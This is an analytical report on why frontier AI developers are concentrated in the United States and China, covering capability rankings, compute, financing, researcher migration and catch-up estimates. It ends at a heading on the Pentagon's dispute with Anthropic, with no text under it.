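# Where Frontier AI Is Developed and How Countries Try to Host a Developer

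## Which countries host frontier AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They can write, program, analyse and operate other software across many fields, while a narrower system might only read X-rays or recommend films. Few organisations can build one, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Other governments therefore rely on foreign companies for a technology they expect to matter to their economies and security. Some have responded by backing a domestic company, while others try to attract foreign laboratories and data centres or develop less capable models of their own. How well these approaches have worked depends on what counts as a frontier developer and what it means to host one.

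A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Companies that only adapt or resell another organisation's models do not qualify. The host country is the country whose law governs the developer's headquarters. A middle power is a country with economic or regulatory weight that hosts no frontier developer. Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres.

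The phrase "at or near" is open to interpretation, and California's legislature tried to make the definition precise with a numerical threshold. Its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one on which other systems can be built) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies this threshold to countries. It classifies a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, on published third-party estimates at 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model above the threshold. France and Canada are its boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but with too little compute to exceed the threshold.

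California's compute threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates compute when developers do not disclose it, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and marks both estimates as speculative. Both models fall below the threshold, although GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship in August 2025. A low compute estimate is therefore not enough to exclude Mistral or Cohere from the frontier. Deciding whether they belong there requires looking at how well their models perform.

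### The five parts of hosting

Hosting a developer involves five things that can be split between countries: its headquarters, ownership, research staff, the data centres where it trains its models, and legal jurisdiction over it.

In *AI supply chain country report*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Liu and Turobov (2026) draw part of this distinction for the whole AI supply chain. They separate headquarters territory, where a supplier has its head office, from production territory, where the work physically happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes government control.

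An AI developer's owners, researchers and legal jurisdiction matter as much as its other parts. Owners appoint the management and collect the profits. Researchers have the know-how, and they can leave. Having many researchers doesn't guarantee a country a frontier developer. Switzerland and Singapore have none, yet they have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world. Each has about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web edition of an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). A developer usually falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its headquarters, but laws from elsewhere can also apply to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they trained them. According to Schwab and colleagues,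 a middle power lacks the ability to license or tax the companies that build the models.

A frontier developer's staff, owner and compute can be in different countries, as with Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London, where many of its researchers work, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Its compute comes from Google, which decides where to put the data centers. British law covers the London premises and staff, but Alphabet, which has the final say over what DeepMind trains and releases, is under American law.

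Sources disagree on whether to count DeepMind as British or American. The full edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts DeepMind's work under Google in its tally of companies. Its tally of countries credits a country when at least one author of the paper behind a model works at an institution there, and it gives the United Kingdom one notable model for 2025, a year in which Google produced 12. Epoch AI labels the Gemini models as both American and British, but also writes that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The two statements cannot follow the same rule, because Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models with both labels, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same dataset. Schwab et al. list the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions with no frontier developer, which makes sense only if Google, rather than DeepMind, counts as the developer.

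For comparing national strategies, it is most useful to define the developer as the organisation that decides what to train and sell. By that definition, the United States hosts Google DeepMind, and Britain has a large and valuable laboratory that belongs to an American company.

### The leading developers

The leading US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with Meta behind them. In frontier AI, Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines are best known for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. China's leading developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, ByteDance and MiniMax.

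The broadest comparison that includes a company from a third country comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. The scores below are for March 2026, as reported by Stanford HAI. The last column uses the standard chess formula to convert the gap in scores into an expected win rate, ignoring ties.

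| Developer | Host country | Arena score | Points behind leader | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | United States | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | United States | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | United States | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| ByteDance | China | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| Z.ai | China | 1,454 | 49 | 57% |
| Alibaba | China | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
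| DeepSeek | China | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Mistral AI | France | 1,416 | 87 | 62% |
| Meta | United States | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

Mistral was only eight points behind DeepSeek and well ahead of Meta, whose releases had slowed. But Mistral's score was barely above the 1,405 that the top American model, from OpenAI, had in February 2025. The strongest company outside the two main hosts was therefore roughly a year behind the leader.

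China's position improved after March. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind those two models. Chinese companies also no longer all rank behind American ones. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, launched in June, was better at agentic tasks such as creating software than anything then available from Google.

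Developers in other countries are further from the frontier, or their distance from it is harder to estimate. Cohere, in Canada, appears in few of these rankings, and the main evidence on it is that its models were trained with less compute than California's threshold. South Korea has several developers. LG AI Research released four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek. SK Telecom leads a consortium that trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch rather than building on another developer's model. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 33 billion parameters active at a time and about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data for A.X K1. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fiftieth of California's threshold and about half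 of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025.

### Counting models

The most quoted measure of national output is a count of "notable" models. The web edition of Stanford HAI's report credits the United States with 59 in 2025 and China with 35. The full edition, covering the same year, credits the United States with 50, China with 30, South Korea with five, and France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong with one each. The lower counts use a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding older models as it finds them. The ratio of US to Chinese models is about 1.7 to 1 in both editions, so the discrepancy has little effect on the comparison between the two countries.

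The widely used count of notable models is a fair indicator of how many active developers a country has, but a weak one of how good the best of them is. Epoch's staff pick models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates, and Stanford HAI warns that the resulting list is not a census. A model with authors in two countries counts for both. Most importantly, developers that release models more often tend to have higher counts. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, but in March 2026 Anthropic led Arena, with Alibaba 54 points behind.

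### The size of the gap

Stanford HAI says the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", putting it at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is the 39-point difference between the Arena scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, divided by the lower score. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 56% in the table is more informative. It means that voters would prefer the American model slightly more often than not.

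Votes also have weaknesses as a measure of the frontier. When two models both handle an ordinary request well, votes are weak evidence of which would do better on a day-long task. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can test model variants privately on Arena and that training on Arena-style conversations raises Arena scores. A high rank may therefore partly reflect practice on the platform.

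Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, measured it this way for open-weight models, as summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Artificial Analysis changes its index often, so Raschka used one early version throughout. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 some 93 days earlier, so the reported gap was about three months. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

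The 2.7% gap and the three-month lag are consistent, because voters may barely notice a few months' progress when the whole field is improving quickly. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only five Arena points, or 0.4%, behind the top American model, but on Raschka's scale it came out 130 days after a closed model had reached the same level.

Raschka's method also gives different lags for the same model depending on the date of measurement. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that was 64 days old. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because open-weight developers had released nothing newer. The lag is always shortest on launch day, when most articles about the gap appear. Comparing lags at launch is fairer, and by that measure the Chinese releases have narrowed the gap, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

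A second complication is that Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. The approximation is reasonable because nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, as the analyst firm RedMonk found in a survey reported by @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. But Chinese companies have closed models too. In March 2026 the best Chinese model on Arena was closed and scored ten points above the best open-weight model, so comparing open with closed models overstated China's distance from the leader on that date.

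Epoch AI has compared Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The French model Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier, in September 2024. These scores are rough. Epoch's 90% interval for Mistral Medium 3 runs from 125 to 136, and its interval for Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, which is larger than the nine-point gap between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro.

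For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI reported a smaller lag, this time between open and closed models, averaging four months, or eight points. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a leading company releases a much better model, its rivals are many points behind but only a few weeks late, so converting points to months at the average rate gives a longer lag than counting calendar days.

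Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a commentary on that model's release, put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated it at 4.4 months using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its estimate applies to models running on large rented servers. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more accelerator chips in Mozilla's recommended set-up. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the same chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The relevant gap may therefore be larger for a government that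 wants to run a model on its own machines.

There are two reasons to think the gap is longer than three or four months. First, the estimate depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Training towards public tests would produce that pattern, though private tests may also be harder. Second, an average can hide larger gaps in particular skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei's company sells competing models, and he made the estimate ten weeks before Kimi K3 was released. Still, RedMonk's later survey also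 suggests that skills are uneven, since Kimi K3 ranked third on a well-known programming benchmark but tenth on an index closer to everyday professional work.

Raschka's comparison and Arena's both cover only models that the public can use, so they leave out any models that companies in either country keep in-house.

Chinese laboratories lead American ones in usage on at least one marketplace, OpenRouter, which routes requests to hundreds of models. Mint reports that its customers used the top American and top Chinese laboratories about equally in May 2026, measured by volume of text, and that in June American use rose by two-thirds while Chinese use tripled. That implies a Chinese share of about 64% between the two, close to the 63% that RedMonk cites for companies' use of the marketplace in early July. Revenue was split differently, with closed providers taking 96% of model revenue there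 between May and September 2025. Neither the usage nor the revenue figures include customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Where the compute is

The United States and China together have 90% of the world's frontier compute, for both building and running models, according to CNAS. The United States alone has the majority, far more than China. The 90% figure is plausible, but the evidence is old for this field. Although CNAS last updated its text in August 2026, the figure rests on an Epoch AI dataset of chip clusters from June 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to the end of 2025, when it reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If that pace continued, about three-quarters of the capacity in place in August 2026 was installed after the dataset appeared. The two countries' combined share could have risen or fallen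 since.

In its August text, CNAS also states that "virtually all" of the 50 top-ranked models come from the two countries, citing Arena's leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. A version in circulation omits "virtually", but the more careful wording is better because Mistral was a few points behind DeepSeek in March.

A share of compute by location describes what Liu and Turobov call production territory. An American company's cluster in a third country counts for that country, so companies from the two host countries may control more than the 90% of compute located there. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count also goes by location and ignores their size. Further up the supply chain, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though Taiwan hosts no frontier developer.

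### More companies, the same two countries

Concentration by company and by country have changed differently. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the best model performance available at each price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, though a position on it typically lasts only a few months. The wider field of developers making language models for reasoning, coding and similar work grew faster, from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

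The eight developers are on the economic frontier, which is based on price as well as capability. A middling model can be on that frontier if no better model costs as little, which favours the low-priced Chinese models. But Arena scores show a similar crowding at the top, where the gap between the first and fourth companies fell from about 97 points in early 2025 to fewer than 25 a year later.

None of this has spread frontier development to more countries. The OECD says the eight include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. It names no third country among them and finds that these two produce the overwhelming majority of leading models. Buyers in Berlin or Seoul have far more suppliers to choose from than in 2023, but a government that wants jurisdiction over one is still behind the same two countries.

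## Why frontier developers gather in the same places

A company has to spend billions of dollars on compute before it can sell a frontier model, which rules out most companies. Money, chips and researchers can all cross borders, but the remaining companies are in two countries because a developer needs lenders, experienced researchers and revenue at the same time, and very few places offer all three.

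### Training costs

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each model, they identified the chips and the length of the run, then added the cost of the energy to the cost of the hardware, counting only the share of the hardware's useful life that the run took up. They found that this total had grown 2.4-fold a year.

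Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the report's figure. Over five years, the revision from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold annual growth raises the total cost increase from 80-fold to 525-fold.

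Developers pay for experiments, failed runs and inference as well as the final training run. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Lower salaries for skilled engineers therefore give a country only a limited cost advantage.

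### Chips and electricity

Making AI hardware has not given Taiwan or South Korea a frontier developer, although Stanford HAI lists two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, among the three leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. The ability to buy chips in enormous numbers matters more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are American or have an American owner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That was about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Chinese developers have smaller budgets and also face American controls on chip sales.

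The chips need electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. Campbell Hutcheson, in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), explains that empty land can't replace a site that has a large grid connection, permits, equipment and builders ready to start. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack therefore worked with several site owners at once, and got capacity sooner than any one owner could have supplied it.

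Other countries with spare power can compete to host data centres. But a developer can rent machines thousands of kilometres from its offices, so electricity supply explains where data centres are built better than it explains where developers have their headquarters.

### Capital

Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, or 83% of the world total, and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. Companies in California alone received $218 billion. The $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single round in March was more than three times the Chinese total for the year.

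These private investment figures explain America's position much better than China's. European AI companies received $20.9 billion, more than Chinese ones did, yet Europe has no frontier developer. Part of the explanation is that the figures leave out state money. Chinese guidance funds, which the government sets up to earn a return while serving its priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for models with money from their other businesses, without holding a funding round.

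American developers can also borrow on a scale that would have seemed odd for such young companies. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of computing infrastructure in the United States, at a time when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. The larger part works as follows:

- Lenders led by funds under the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this transaction.
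- That company buys Google's AI chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.
- If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Most of the lenders with Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it required 8.5%. The difference overstates the guarantee's value because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google gives similar support for five data centres, for which the owners borrowed another $15.2 billion.

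A developer in Paris or Seoul could approach the same lenders, but it would probably also need a supplier as rich as Broadcom or Google to back the debt, and a supplier has most reason to do that for a very large customer. Foreign investors also fund American projects. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, are partners in Stargate, a plan for $100 billion to $500 billion of data centres across the United States.

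This advantage could shrink if lenders lose confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that few other industries would tolerate so much debt relative to income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. So far, though, Hutcheson's case suggests that financing is not holding the leading developers back.

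### Researchers

Inventors tend to be more productive near other people in their field. Enrico Moretti measured this effect in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), using American patents from 1971 to 2007. Inventors produced more patents after moving to a larger cluster, and doubling a cluster's size raised output by about 5%. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline roughly halved the high-tech cluster. Inventors there who worked outside Kodak and photography became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors in other cities, which is hard to explain unless inventors benefit from having others nearby. However, patents are an imperfect measure of progress in AI, and the data end long before large language models.

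Job changes are one way know-how spreads. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian clusters had similar rates, which suggests that state law plays a part, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival.

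The movement of staff between companies probably matters more as developers publish less. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training data or the length of their training runs. A rival that wants to know how a model was trained has good reason to hire someone who worked on it. Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised $2 billion in its first round, more than private investors put into all South Korean AI companies in 2025.

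Researchers are far less concentrated than money. The table combines Stanford HAI's figures for both. The researcher counts come from the data firm Zeki, which covers authors and inventors outside China. The last column shows average monthly net arrivals multiplied by 12.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | AI authors and inventors | Investment per person | Net arrivals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
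| United States | $285.9bn | 220,520 | $1,300,000 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9bn | 34,370 | $170,000 | +62 |
| France | $4.4bn | 18,820 | $230,000 | +1 |
| Canada | $4.3bn | 31,450 | $140,000 | −85 |
| India | $4.1bn | 50,460 | $80,000 | −203 |
| Germany | $3.9bn | 48,520 | $80,000 | −29 |
| Singapore | $1.8bn | 6,610 | $280,000 | −31 |
| South Korea | $1.8bn | 5,960 | $300,000 | −21 |

Britain, Canada and Germany each have a large pool of AI researchers, but less money to fund them than the United States has. The United States has six times as many researchers as Britain but 48 times the investment.

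### Revenue

Revenue from a leading model pays for the compute behind the next one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share. Every other company that mainly develops models had annual revenue below $1 billion at its last estimate, in late 2025 or 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

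Falling prices make it hard for developers behind the leader to earn much. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. A developer that reaches a given level of capability a year after the leader has to sell it for about half of what the leader could charge at first.

A developer's customers do not have to live in the country that hosts it. Subscribers in Singapore, for example, help pay for the development of American models. According to Stanford HAI, 61% of people in Singapore use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranks 24th in the world.

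However, a new developer can reach the frontier without high revenue if it has enough capital, though it needs revenue to sustain it afterwards. Stanford HAI's latest estimates put xAI's annual revenue at $428 million and Mistral's at $400 million, yet in March 2026 xAI ranked second on Arena, 79 points above Mistral. xAI had one of the world's five largest stocks of compute, which it could not have paid for out of sales.

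### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A country could therefore wait until it can afford the capabilities of today's frontier.

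How long would it wait? Suppose a follower's budget is *k* times smaller than the leader's and stays flat, and the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a model as good as today's best needs 2^(−t/h) of the compute it needs now. The follower can afford it once that fraction has fallen to 1/*k*, which gives

t = h × log₂(k).

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would reach the same level about 27 months later, since a tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings.

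If both budgets grow *g*-fold a year and the ratio between them stays the same, the follower benefits from its own growth as well:

t = log₂(k) ÷ (1/h + log₂(g)/12).

With *g* at 3.5, a tenfold gap in budgets corresponds to a lag of 12 months. Both calculations assume that the two developers have equal know-how and that chip performance per dollar stays constant.

Most newer estimates show the compute requirement falling faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it falls sixfold each year, or ninefold among the most efficient models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table repeats the calculations for a tenfold gap. Its last column includes hardware gains by assuming that both developers' compute grows fivefold a year.

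| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Lag, flat budget | Lag, both budgets grow 3.5-fold | Lag, with better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 12 months | 40 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 2.83-fold (2024 estimate) | 8 months | 27 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 4.6 months | 15 months | 9 months | 8 months |
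| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 2.1 months | 7 months | 5 months | 5 months |

The flat-budget results range from seven months to more than three years, so they are of little use for planning. The results with growing budgets vary less, because much of the follower's catching up comes from its own spending. They also depend only weakly on the size of the budget gap. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be twice as far behind as one with a tenth.

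The flat-budget column also understates the follower's difficulty, because it gives the time needed to reach *today's* frontier, and the leader will have moved on by then. If the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold a year while the follower's stays flat, the follower falls another four months behind each year on Epoch AI's best guess, and another six to seven months on the 2024 estimate. A single large grant can bring a developer close to the frontier for a while, but to stay there the developer needs a budget that grows about as fast as the leader's.

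Some estimates of catching up are faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It finds a 60-fold yearly fall using a weighted average and 16-fold using the median, and forecasts about 20-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers can easily match a wasteful leader with much less compute, so the 60-fold figure is a poor guide to how soon anyone could match an efficient one.

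Equal know-how is the weakest of the assumptions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, and it may also gain less from the same discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and a 26-fold advantage in runs 30 times larger. If the benefits of other advances also grow with scale, some of the measured progress is available only to developers with large budgets. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates the trend to 10²³.

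The estimates rest on the same assumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that its earlier statistical work treated all developers as equally skilled at any one time, and that correcting this could make its estimate of progress up to nine times slower, or faster.

Measured lags offer a rough check on the table. Chinese models lag by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data, which matches the table's best guess for a tenfold gap in training compute. The four-month lag of open-weight models in early 2026 would correspond to a gap of less than fourfold. Some of the best Chinese developers may be that close in compute. They may also be learning from the leaders' models, an effect the formula leaves out.

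### Imitation and open models

Laboratories behind the leader do not have to rediscover everything. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in the gap between open and closed models. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. It counts three such eras so far: early scaling, reasoning models and agents.

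One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Savings of that size would outweigh a tenfold difference in budgets. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it is much more useful for following the frontier than for leading it.

Published research also spreads know-how. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, whose author warned that the company had "no moat" to keep rivals out. Several companies have since caught up with Google and with one another, which partly supports the warning. The leading American developers have responded by disclosing less, and they don't release their training code.

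Open-weight models let a newcomer start from a finished model and skip the most expensive step, but they also threaten the leading developers' income. Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. Both were speaking about everyday work, and customers were still paying for the best models for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, so cheaper alternatives had not yet stopped the leaders from paying for more compute.

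### Fewer researchers are moving to the United States

If researchers stopped coming to the United States, the American cluster would eventually weaken. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. The chart behind this claim shows arrivals minus departures, so the drop could mean that fewer people are coming, more are leaving, or both.

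The United States has largely stopped adding to its lead through migration, though it still gained more researchers than it lost in 2025. Its net gain peaked in 2022 at an average of 325 people a month and fell to 26 a month in 2025. The 2025 total of 312 added 0.14% to the 220,520 people already there. Britain had a net gain of 62 people, or 0.18% of its much smaller pool.

These data also show little sign of a rival destination. Britain's gain was the largest outside the United States, Saudi Arabia gained 37 people and Denmark 25, while Canada, which drew many researchers around 2020, lost 85. The data do not cover China, so they cannot show how many Chinese researchers now stay at home or go back. That is a serious gap, because China is the country best placed to employ them at the frontier.

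A head count also doesn't distinguish authors and inventors by skill. A few hundred who know how to run the largest training runs may matter more to a developer than tens of thousands of others.

### Why newcomers appear in the same countries

Imitation, open weights and departing staff spread knowledge but supply little compute or capital. A team that leaves an American laboratory can raise money from investors who already know its members, hire former colleagues without asking anyone to emigrate, and rent chips from the same cloud companies. A team with the same knowledge in a country without such investors has to raise money abroad or move. This is why the OECD counted more developers at the economic frontier but still found them in only two countries.

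China shows that a second cluster is possible. It had state funds, large technology companies with other sources of income, and several competing developers. Countries with only one promising developer are in a weaker position because local researchers have few comparable employers to move between and the developer has few experienced people nearby to hire.

Governments can provide capital, but they would struggle to increase it fast enough. A programme that starts at $1 billion a year would need about $43 billion in its fourth year to keep pace with leaders whose costs grow 3.5-fold annually. Private developers have kept up this growth because their revenue and their lenders' expectations rose too. They cannot keep it up indefinitely, since the world's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leaders' budgets grow more slowly, a government that keeps raising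 its own could begin to narrow the gap.

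## United States: a host that can cut off foreign users

American developers raise most of their money from private investors and lenders, so the federal government has not had to pay for a frontier model. The government helps them mainly by making data centres easier to build and by looking for customers abroad. In 2026 it also began deciding who could use certain models, and for 18 days in June its licensing rules covered every foreign user of two Anthropic models.

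### Permits, exports and contracts

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the plan's domestic aims as more data centres, chip factories and energy supply, and a larger skilled workforce. That month President Trump also signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. This helps developers because sites with permits and a big grid connection are scarce. But utilities handle most grid connections and local authorities decide on land use, so much of the delay is outside federal control.

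The plan aims to export a "full-stack" package of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. The administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards. Foreign sales also give developers revenue to spend on the next model.

Federal contracts matter less as a source of income. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, and by August 2026 the company was earning nearly that much every day. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract in a dispute over its terms.

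### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

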